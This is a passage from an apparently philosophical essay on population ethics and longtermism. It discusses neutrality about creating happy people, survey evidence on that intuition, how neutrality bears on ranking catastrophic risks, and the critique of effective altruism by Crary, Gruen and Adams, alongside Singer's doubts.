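| Crowded world | 1 trillion at 1 | 1,000 billion |

By neutrality, adding the 990 billion people does not make utopia worse. The crowded world has as many people as the enlarged utopia and more total wellbeing, so it is better, at least for anyone who compares populations of equal size by their totals. The crowded world therefore cannot be worse than the original utopia, even though the original 10 billion people have lost nearly everything. Someone who gives up comparing totals can avoid this conclusion, but appealing to parity alone is not enough.

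### The barren rock

Chappell thinks neutrality also has repugnant implications. If adding good lives makes nothing better, the prospect of a future utopia is no better than that of a barren rock, and a good enough party for people now alive could make up for the absence of all later generations. He asks readers who find the party appealing to imagine Cleopatra making the same choice two thousand years ago, which would have prevented everyone alive today from existing.

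The Cleopatra example is persuasive partly because readers imagine themselves losing something. If she had chosen the party, nobody would have missed out on the future, because the people who would have lived in it would never have existed. A person can love being alive and still think that an earlier generation could permissibly have been the last. Most people also want their children and their work to outlast them, so the party would have to make up for that loss too. The barren rock example is harder to explain away. If neutrality is right, someone who could bring about either a planet of flourishing people or a lifeless one would have no reason to prefer the first, which many people will find hard to believe.

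Chappell's other argument concerns a single life. A life made up of enough barely pleasant moments contains more total happiness than a century of bliss, but most people would choose the century. They can't justify that choice by being neutral about extra time, since dying young would then be no worse than living long. A defender of neutrality can reply that someone who dies young loses those years, whereas someone never conceived loses nothing. This difference is real, so one can be neutral about extra people without being neutral about extra years. But the preference for the century still needs an explanation. Perhaps no quantity of drab pleasure adds up to great happiness. Whatever the explanation is, it might also explain why utopia is better than the crowded world, and Setiya could then avoid the repugnant conclusion without neutrality.

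A more radical reply is to reject the puzzle. The proofs that every theory of population ethics has some unwelcome implication assume that all possible worlds can be ranked by their total welfare, and that welfare can always go up or down in small steps. People who only judge particular worlds, described in detail, have not accepted those assumptions, so they are not contradicting themselves. Chappell thinks this abandons moral theory instead of improving it. The reply also has a practical drawback. People without a theory have little to guide them when they face a choice unlike any they have judged before, such as one involving a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity.

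### Do people share the intuition?

Setiya calls MacAskill's claims about population "counterintuitive", and many defenders of neutrality rely on the claim that it is common sense. In *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, Spears (2020) tested this claim. Participants read about a happy couple with two children who could not decide whether to have a third. They then classified possible facts about the child as ethical reasons to have it, ethical reasons not to have it, or ethically irrelevant.

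In two surveys, of 232 and 186 people, about 74 and 75 per cent respectively said that an "especially good and happy life" was a reason to bring someone into existence and that an especially unhappy one was a reason not to. Only 12.5 and 15.1 per cent gave the answers that fit neutrality, counting misery as a reason against and happiness as irrelevant.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these answers do not show what people think about happiness as such. A joyful child might be good for its parents and siblings. An undecided couple may fear that their child will be ill, and learning that it will be happy removes that fear. Happiness might also make up for the pains that any life contains without being a reason to create the life, but participants could not say this because they could only call happiness a reason in favour, a reason against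 or irrelevant.

Two larger differences in Spears's own data support Aaron's caution. When Spears asked other participants to judge lives on a scale from 0 to 10, no more than about 47 per cent counted even a perfect 10 as a reason to have the child. In one of these studies, with 239 people, the figure was about 56 per cent among those who had first taken a short test designed to make them think carefully, and about 38 per cent among the rest. Spears also told some participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, but this did not change their answers. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know that others would be equally well off.

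The confounding factors Aaron lists could plausibly explain many of the answers, though he has not shown that they do. Even on the lower figures, nearly half of the participants saw a reason to create a very happy person, so not everyone takes neutrality for granted. Not everyone takes its denial for granted either. *The psychology of population ethics*, which reports other studies of this kind, warns that most people have never thought about such questions and that their answers depend on the wording. Besides relying on surveys, Spears argues in his *Reply to Aaron* that refusing to count happiness as a reason for creating someone conflicts with combinations of principles that have strong support of their own.

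### Ninety-nine per cent and everyone

Setiya asks readers to compare world peace, the death of 99 per cent of humanity, and extinction. He thinks many people would see a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. Longtermists see a bigger difference between the last two, because the survivors of the second outcome could rebuild.

If only people now alive count, the death of 99 per cent of them is a loss of 7.92 billion lives, and extinction adds another 80 million, so the first loss is 99 times the second. If 8 trillion future lives also count, the additional loss from extinction is about a thousand times the first. Crary regards the debate about neutrality as empty, but on these figures its outcome determines which loss is larger.

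Steele doubts that neutrality gives Setiya the answer he wants. If two people each have a welfare of 3, neutrality implies that adding a third person at 3 makes the world no better. If the second person instead has 4 and the third only 1, the outcome is worse than having all three at 3, since the total is lower and the welfare less equal. It therefore can't be better than the original world of two, even though one of them has gained and the only other change is an extra life worth living. In the same way, adding people can cancel out a loss.

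John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because a change in population that is supposed not to matter cancels out changes that do. He applies it to global warming, which will probably greatly raise or lower the number of people who ever live. If that change is neutral, he argues, we would have to conclude that warming is probably neutral too.

World peace differs from extinction in the same two ways, because billions of existing people benefit and trillions of new people come to exist. Under greedy neutrality, the new people can cancel out the benefit to existing people, so peace may be no better than extinction. Steele thinks this is arguably the most disturbing thing about neutrality, and it is certainly not what Setiya means.

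Setiya can avoid this by talking about reasons for action instead of ranking whole worlds. The billions who would die give us an overwhelming reason to choose peace, and the possible trillions don't cancel it because they give us no reason either way. This fits his conclusion that "we should care about making the lives of those who will exist better". But his argument then relies little on parity between outcomes, and he needs an account of reasons such as Frick's.

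### Which risks would lose priority

Neutrality would hardly affect work on dangers that threaten billions of people now alive, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and an AI catastrophe, so long as the work lowers the risk by enough. It would count against projects whose main benefit is a larger future population, such as refuges for a handful of survivors, settlements on other planets, and very expensive efforts to reduce the risk of extinction by a tiny amount. If humanity died out because people freely chose to have fewer children, neutrality would give no reason to regret the missing generations, though the last people might still suffer.

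If possible people did not count, catastrophes that fall short of extinction would matter more relative to extinction. *Population ethics*, by Belshaw, reproduces passages in which Setiya says he is most alarmed by how little MacAskill is alarmed. A study that MacAskill commissioned found that society would probably survive a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of people, and MacAskill writes that even with fifteen degrees of warming, the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Setiya cites the journalist Mark Lynas, who describes dead oceans and possible firestorms at six degrees. This part of the dispute is factual, and if Lynas is right, longtermists have as much reason for alarm as Setiya does. But if MacAskill is right, the total view treats the loss of nearly everyone alive as a small part of what is at stake.

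Plant calls neutrality a "severe challenge to longtermism". Neutrality threatens the large-future argument, but not the case for improving the lives of whoever will exist. A dictatorship that used powerful AI to entrench itself for centuries would make many lives worse without reducing their number. MacAskill notes that people who accept neutrality may care more about preventing this than about making the future long.

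Plant also objects that almost anything we do now changes who is born later, so a policy that leads to Bob being born instead of Angela has not made life better for either of them. Setiya cannot easily use this objection, because his reply to MacAskill allows that having a child with a wellbeing level of 90 is a better outcome than having a different child at 60. Someone who accepts that can also prefer a free future population to an oppressed one of the same size, even if no one would belong to both. Setiya names "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanent, alongside pandemics and nuclear war as risks we may be doing much too little about.

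Plant also doubts that longtermism is needed to justify these priorities. We already have reason to care about pandemics, wars and AI, and he notes that advanced AI seemed "a very present concern" after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. This supports the present-lives argument, which does not settle how these risks rank against relieving poverty.

### The human story

Setiya does want humanity to survive. Long Now Boston published unattributed lines about continuing "the human story" that are almost certainly his, because they accompany a summary of his December 2022 talk there and a neighbouring quotation nearly repeats a sentence of his review. The lines include the words "mere survival is not enough". Humanity's unfinished business also includes its untapped creativity and its "inhibited capacity for love".

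For the same reason, Setiya disagrees with longtermists about who should inherit the future. He writes that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share", whereas the largest estimates of future lives include digital minds. If machines replaced people and flourished, a total utilitarian might count it as a success, but it would presumably not continue the human story. That gives humans a good reason to want human successors, but a much weaker reason to disregard the machines' welfare if they turn out to be able to suffer.

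Setiya's concern about unfinished business also complicates his comparison of the three outcomes. Some of that business may still get done if 1 per cent of humanity survives, but none of it will if nobody does. Setiya therefore has a reason to see a large gap between the second outcome and the third, even though he does not count the trillions of people who might have lived. He does not say how large he thinks this gap is compared with the deaths of 7.92 billion people.

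## The objection of Crary, Gruen and Adams that an impartial method hides injustice

Setiya accepts that population ethics addresses a real question but disputes MacAskill's answer. Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen reject the method that leads to the question. All three work on animal ethics, and they edited *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), which its publisher calls the first book-length critique of effective altruism.

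### A book about animals, with a coda on longtermism

Crary (2020) writes in *Letter to a Young Philosopher* that the project began at an animal law and policy meeting in Miami in February 2020. Animals remained its main subject, and eleven of the seventeen chapters concern them, as Weltman notes in a review with the same title as the book. The contributors include philosophers, food activists, founders of animal sanctuaries, lawyers and theologians. Srinivasan wrote the foreword.

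Much of the book is about who gets funded. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary 2021), the article on which Crary's chapter is based, examines the 2019 ratings of Animal Charity Evaluators, which ranks animal charities on effective altruist principles. Of the nine organisations that received its two highest ratings, at least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluators said they were more confident in estimates of the short-term effects of such reforms than in estimates of the effects of changing the whole system. Crary grants that the reforms lessen many animals' pain, but she thinks they may also help the industry to last.

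Two activists, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, give the book's best examples of what outsiders miss. Campaigns for meat substitutes do little for poor communities of colour in the United States, or for Brazilians outside the cities, because they can't afford the products or find them in a nearby supermarket. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, agrees that members of a community often know what will work there. But he doubts that this knowledge can replace other evidence, because even the people harmed by a social problem may not understand its causes.

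Other reviewers disagreed more. Dan Boscov-Ellen, an environmental philosopher, called the book's argument "devastating" in *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, published in Oxford Public Philosophy. Gary Francione, a legal scholar who also opposes effective altruism, complained in the same publication, in *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, that most contributors object to who receives the money rather than to what it pays for, since few of them call for an end to all use of animals. Weltman found that many chapters barely engage with effective altruists' writing and that none discusses their work for people alive today.

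In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) notes that many contributors to Crary, Gruen and Adams's book complain of losing out on grants. He says that critics of this kind show no concern for those who would die if donors listened to them. His criticism is fair, because money that one charity loses usually goes to another, and a book on harm should consider the people that money helps as well as the activists who lose it.

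The editors discuss longtermism in a coda, "Effective Altruism and Future Humans". Weltman says the coda treats the subject in very broad terms, and Crary recommends it mainly for its objection to how longtermists think about animals. Crary makes her full case against putting extinction first in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, which builds on the 2021 article.

### The argument

Put together, the two articles argue as follows.

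1. Longtermists take from consequentialism the idea that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and they usually measure outcomes by well-being.
2. To compare outcomes anywhere in space and time, they assume that people can assess well-being from an abstract, impartial standpoint.
3. But people can understand an injustice only if they know its history and social setting and judge it from an engaged standpoint.
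4. So people who use the impartial method cannot recognise injustice or assess efforts to end it.
5. What is right depends on just and unjust relationships, so abstract questions about the value of larger or smaller populations are empty. Philosophers should dissolve these puzzles instead of solving them.

Crary documents the first two claims. Effective altruists often measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year of perfect health. MacAskill uses this unit to compare sparing ten people AIDS with sparing a hundred people severe arthritis. Crary concedes that someone might be an effective altruist without being a consequentialist, but she sets the question aside because she objects to the impartial standpoint itself. McMahan's reply to Srinivasan, that effective altruism does not depend on utilitarianism, therefore doesn't answer Crary's objection.

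Crary also thinks that effective altruists have misunderstood Bernard Williams's objection to impartial morality, which they take to be that it asks too much of people. She objects that it deprives people of "the resources we need to recognise what matters morally".

She supports this with the work of Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who were at Oxford during and after the Second World War. On their view, words such as "cruel" or "unjust" describe real patterns in the world that only people with the right sensitivities can see. Crary adds an argument from the philosophy of social science that what an action is depends on the concepts people act on. An eviction, for instance, may be ordinary debt collection or the latest step in driving a people off its land, and nobody could tell which from the physical movements alone. Crary sketches this tradition more than she defends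 it, saying only that it is "by no means obvious" that its opponents have the better arguments.

The step from there to the fourth claim is the weakest part of the argument. "Impartial" can mean ignoring history, or it can mean giving everyone's interests equal weight. A person can learn from historians and the evicted families that the land belonged to the families, and then give their interests the same weight as anyone else's. Crary shows that a person who ignores history will misjudge the eviction, but not that weighing interests equally requires ignoring history.

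Foot's work offers Crary a better argument. Suppose I owe £100 to a well-off friend and could do more good by giving it to a poor family. A consequentialist will say that repaying the friend leaves the world slightly worse, even if there are good reasons to keep a general rule of paying debts. Foot holds that helping others is one aim within morality, alongside giving people their due, and that there is no standpoint outside morality from which to call the repayment the worse result. If Foot is right, "the most good" is not a single quantity. But that would show only that effective altruists give justice the wrong kind of weight, which is a smaller failing than being unable to recognise it.

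Crary asserts the last claim with little argument. She calls longtermists' view that extra happy people make the world better an "empty gesture", but she doesn't show where any particular puzzle in population ethics goes wrong. Some of these questions also arise in practice. A government deciding whether to pay for refuges must take some view on whether it matters that anyone is alive after a catastrophe. Crary could give a reason like Scheffler's or Frick's, which doesn't depend on adding up well-being, but she would then be answering the question rather than dissolving it.

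Chappell thinks longtermists can rely on a weaker view than total utilitarianism. He proposes that people who already exist have an extra claim on us, and that we also have a weaker reason to create good lives. If a future life counted for a thousandth as much as a present one, the 8 trillion future people in Setiya's example would still count for as much as everyone now alive. Setiya would reject even the weaker reason to create good lives, and Crary would object to adding up lives in this way.

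Crary's objection is much weaker against the present-lives argument. She accepts that acting rightly often means acting for other people's well-being, and preventing the deaths of eight billion people is as clear a case of that as any. She would still distrust the way Shulman and Thornley price those lives.

### Can effective altruists take injustice into account?

Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer answered the institutional critique in "Activism", a chapter in a 2018 collection that Gruen edited. They admit that effective altruists have relied too much on what is easy to measure. To correct this, they propose assessing coordinated action within and across social movements, drawing on history and on social, political and economic theory. They think this would apply effective altruism's principles better.

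Crary calls this reply valid "to some extent", but objects that Sebo and Singer still judge a movement by what it causes. She argues that people who campaign against racism are trying to change what treatment of others counts as acceptable, and that the results of such efforts belong to "the unpredictable realm of politics". But unpredictable results are still relevant, because campaigners who have to choose between a strike and a lawsuit do so partly by guessing which will work.

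One can also accept the political part of Crary's case without her theory of value. In *Against Effective Altruism* (Leiter Reports, 2021), the philosopher Brian Leiter called the institutional critique "the really decisive one". The political argument alone is easier to defend, but it is also the version that Sebo and Singer can accommodate.

In a 2022 essay, Chappell responds to the editors' claim that nobody can quantify "historically sedimented structural injustices" with effective altruist metrics. He replies that they never explain why, and that although any estimate would be rough, effective altruists already attempt equally rough estimates of the value of humanity's whole future. He then argues, much as Berkey does, that effective altruists should work for systemic change if the evidence favours it, and that the critics have no basis for preferring it if the evidence does not.

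The dilemma is a problem for anyone who objects that effective altruism gets poor results, but not for someone who thinks that a state should return stolen land because it owes the land to its owners, whether or not this is the best use of the state's resources. Chappell allows for such duties and suggests that people could meet them first and then do as much good as possible with what remains. As he warns, this works only if the duties are limited, and they may not be after centuries of colonialism.

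The charge of relying on what is easy to measure also fits badly with concern about extinction, because effective altruists fund work to prevent it even though nobody can run a trial of a method for doing so. Pettigrew thinks their real problem is a lack of imagination. Calculating expected value requires a list of the ways the future might go, and he says that longtermists take their lists from a few prominent people and from science fiction. Liberation movements have thought hard about other ways to organise society, and some have built small communities that provide evidence about how those ways work. A utilitarian can fully accept the advice to learn from these movements, because a calculation that leaves out important possibilities gives the wrong answer by its own standard.

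### The climate charge

Crary's main example of the harm is climate change. She argues that people who rank dangers by whether they could end humanity will care too little about a danger that kills enormous numbers of people but leaves survivors. Climate change mostly kills people from racialised and Indigenous groups, who are vulnerable because of past injustice.

Suppose, for illustration, that warming has a 10 per cent chance of killing a billion people and some other danger has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

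| What counts | Expected loss from warming | Expected loss from the other danger |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 100 million lives | 80 million lives |
| People now alive and 8 trillion future people | 100 million lives | About 80 billion lives |

Warming is a greater danger than extinction if only people now alive count, but only about one eight-hundredth as great if future people count too. The objection is therefore right about the large-future argument, but it does not apply to the present-lives argument, in which a death from heat counts the same as a death in an extinction.

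Ord and MacAskill write less callously about the climate than Crary suggests, though she quotes enough of their work to let readers judge. Ord does not count even thirteen degrees of warming as an existential catastrophe, but he calls it "a global calamity of an unprecedented scale". MacAskill calls it a "colossal injustice" that warming could devastate the poor tropical countries that did least to cause it. Crary objects that he describes this harm as a possibility when people are already dying, and that he does not say how to respond. Both criticisms are fair, judging by the passages she cites.

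She also overstates her case when she writes that neither author really acknowledges that dealing with climate change will require substantial social change. She reports in a footnote that MacAskill says he favours systemic change and wants "companies like Shell to go out of business", but dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he recommends donating to effective charities as the way to achieve it. He may well be wrong about how to achieve systemic change, but that doesn't show that he fails to acknowledge the need for it.

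She also asks why AI should outrank the environment even for someone concerned only with extinction. Ord thinks environmental damage is unlikely to end humanity directly and more likely to cause political instability that leads to some other disaster. Crary replies that an indirect cause may be just as urgent. This is correct, and longtermists can agree, since they care about how much a given effort lowers the total risk. She guesses that longtermists favour AI because they think they have the tools to deal with it.

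Crary's most troubling example comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead argued that people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive, so saving their lives matters substantially more for humanity's future. He later added a note denying that those lives are worth more in themselves and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary points out that the note does not change his reasoning. If almost all value lies in the far future, a person's life today counts mainly for its effects on that future, and few people outside longtermism would accept those effects as a reason to save one child rather than another.

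### Singer's doubts

Singer (2021), in *The hinge of history*, comes close to Crary's practical conclusion while remaining a utilitarian. He discusses Derek Parfit and Holden Karnofsky's idea that people now alive may determine whether intelligent life spreads through the galaxy. He says it "could be true", but he worries about what people might do if they believed it. Concern with extinction can shrink every other problem "to almost nothing" and seem to justify almost any means of survival. Marx never imagined the terror that Lenin and Stalin would defend in the name of his goal, and Singer fears that a vision of a galactic future could be misused in the same way.

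He therefore recommends reducing the risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He says that lifting people out of poverty and educating them is "as likely to move things in the right direction as almost anything else". This work will still have done good if this century turns out not to be decisive.

Crary describes Singer as sceptical that humanity is at a turning point and impatient with the view that additional people make the world better. Singer's essay does not support either description very well. He leaves open whether humanity is at a turning point and does not argue against the value of future lives. He differs from longtermists mainly over what to do, so his position is useful evidence that a utilitarian can decline to put extinction first without changing any moral premise.

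His practical claim needs more support than he gives it. Spending on schools and clinics may make a society wiser, but it is unlikely to lower the risk from AI as much as spending the same money on making AI safe. His stronger point is that work that helps people whether or not it lowers the risk is a good hedge when nobody knows how much the specialised work achieves.

Crary rejects Singer's proposal to drop longtermists' emphasis on extinction and return to effective altruism, because she thinks effective altruism's method fails to detect unjust social structures. His dispute with the longtermists therefore matters little to her, though it determines where a great deal of money goes.

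### Ideas and money

Crary thinks Setiya's critique of MacAskill is one of the best, but "not critical enough". She objects that he treats longtermism as a set of ideas when it is also an ideology with material effects. Her argument also implies a second disagreement, which she doesn't spell out. Setiya defends an answer to the question of whether creating happy people makes the world better, but Crary holds that the question is empty, which would make his answer no better than MacAskill's.

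Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Setiya and Crary, along with Adams and Gruen, among critics who think longtermism would still be false if there were going to be even more future people. Setiya and Crary reach that view from different premises. Setiya holds that extra people add nothing to the case for preventing extinction, while Crary rejects the whole calculation. A reader who wants to use both arguments has to choose between them, at least on whether such a calculation makes sense.

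Crary uses "ideology" to mean a set of beliefs that protects the arrangements its supporters profit from. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. Crary calls the suspected fraud at FTX "a sideshow". She thinks the corruption would remain even if every donor had obeyed the law, because longtermism lets rich people see themselves as humanity's saviours rather than as beneficiaries of an unjust economy.

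This may help to explain why longtermism attracts money, but it does not bear on whether its arguments are sound. Srinivasan anticipates this point in the foreword, saying that political critics should also ask what a movement does in the world. Chappell accepts that test and applies it to the critics. He calculates that if they persuade one person not to give $50,000 a year to the best global health charities, which save a life for around $5,000, about ten more people will die each year. He offers no evidence that the book has deterred any donors, so his claim about its effects is as speculative as many of the claims he criticises.

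Crary has since turned to the AI industry. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (2026), her speech at the Oxford Union in March, she compared AI companies that claim "to safeguard the fate of humanity" with oil companies that advertise their efforts to save polar bears. In April she gave a public talk called *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the limits of the charge, because polar bears are in danger even if an oil company talks about them to launder its reputation. Someone who thinks that AI companies use the risk of extinction as advertising has all the more reason to want governments, not the companies, to deal with it.
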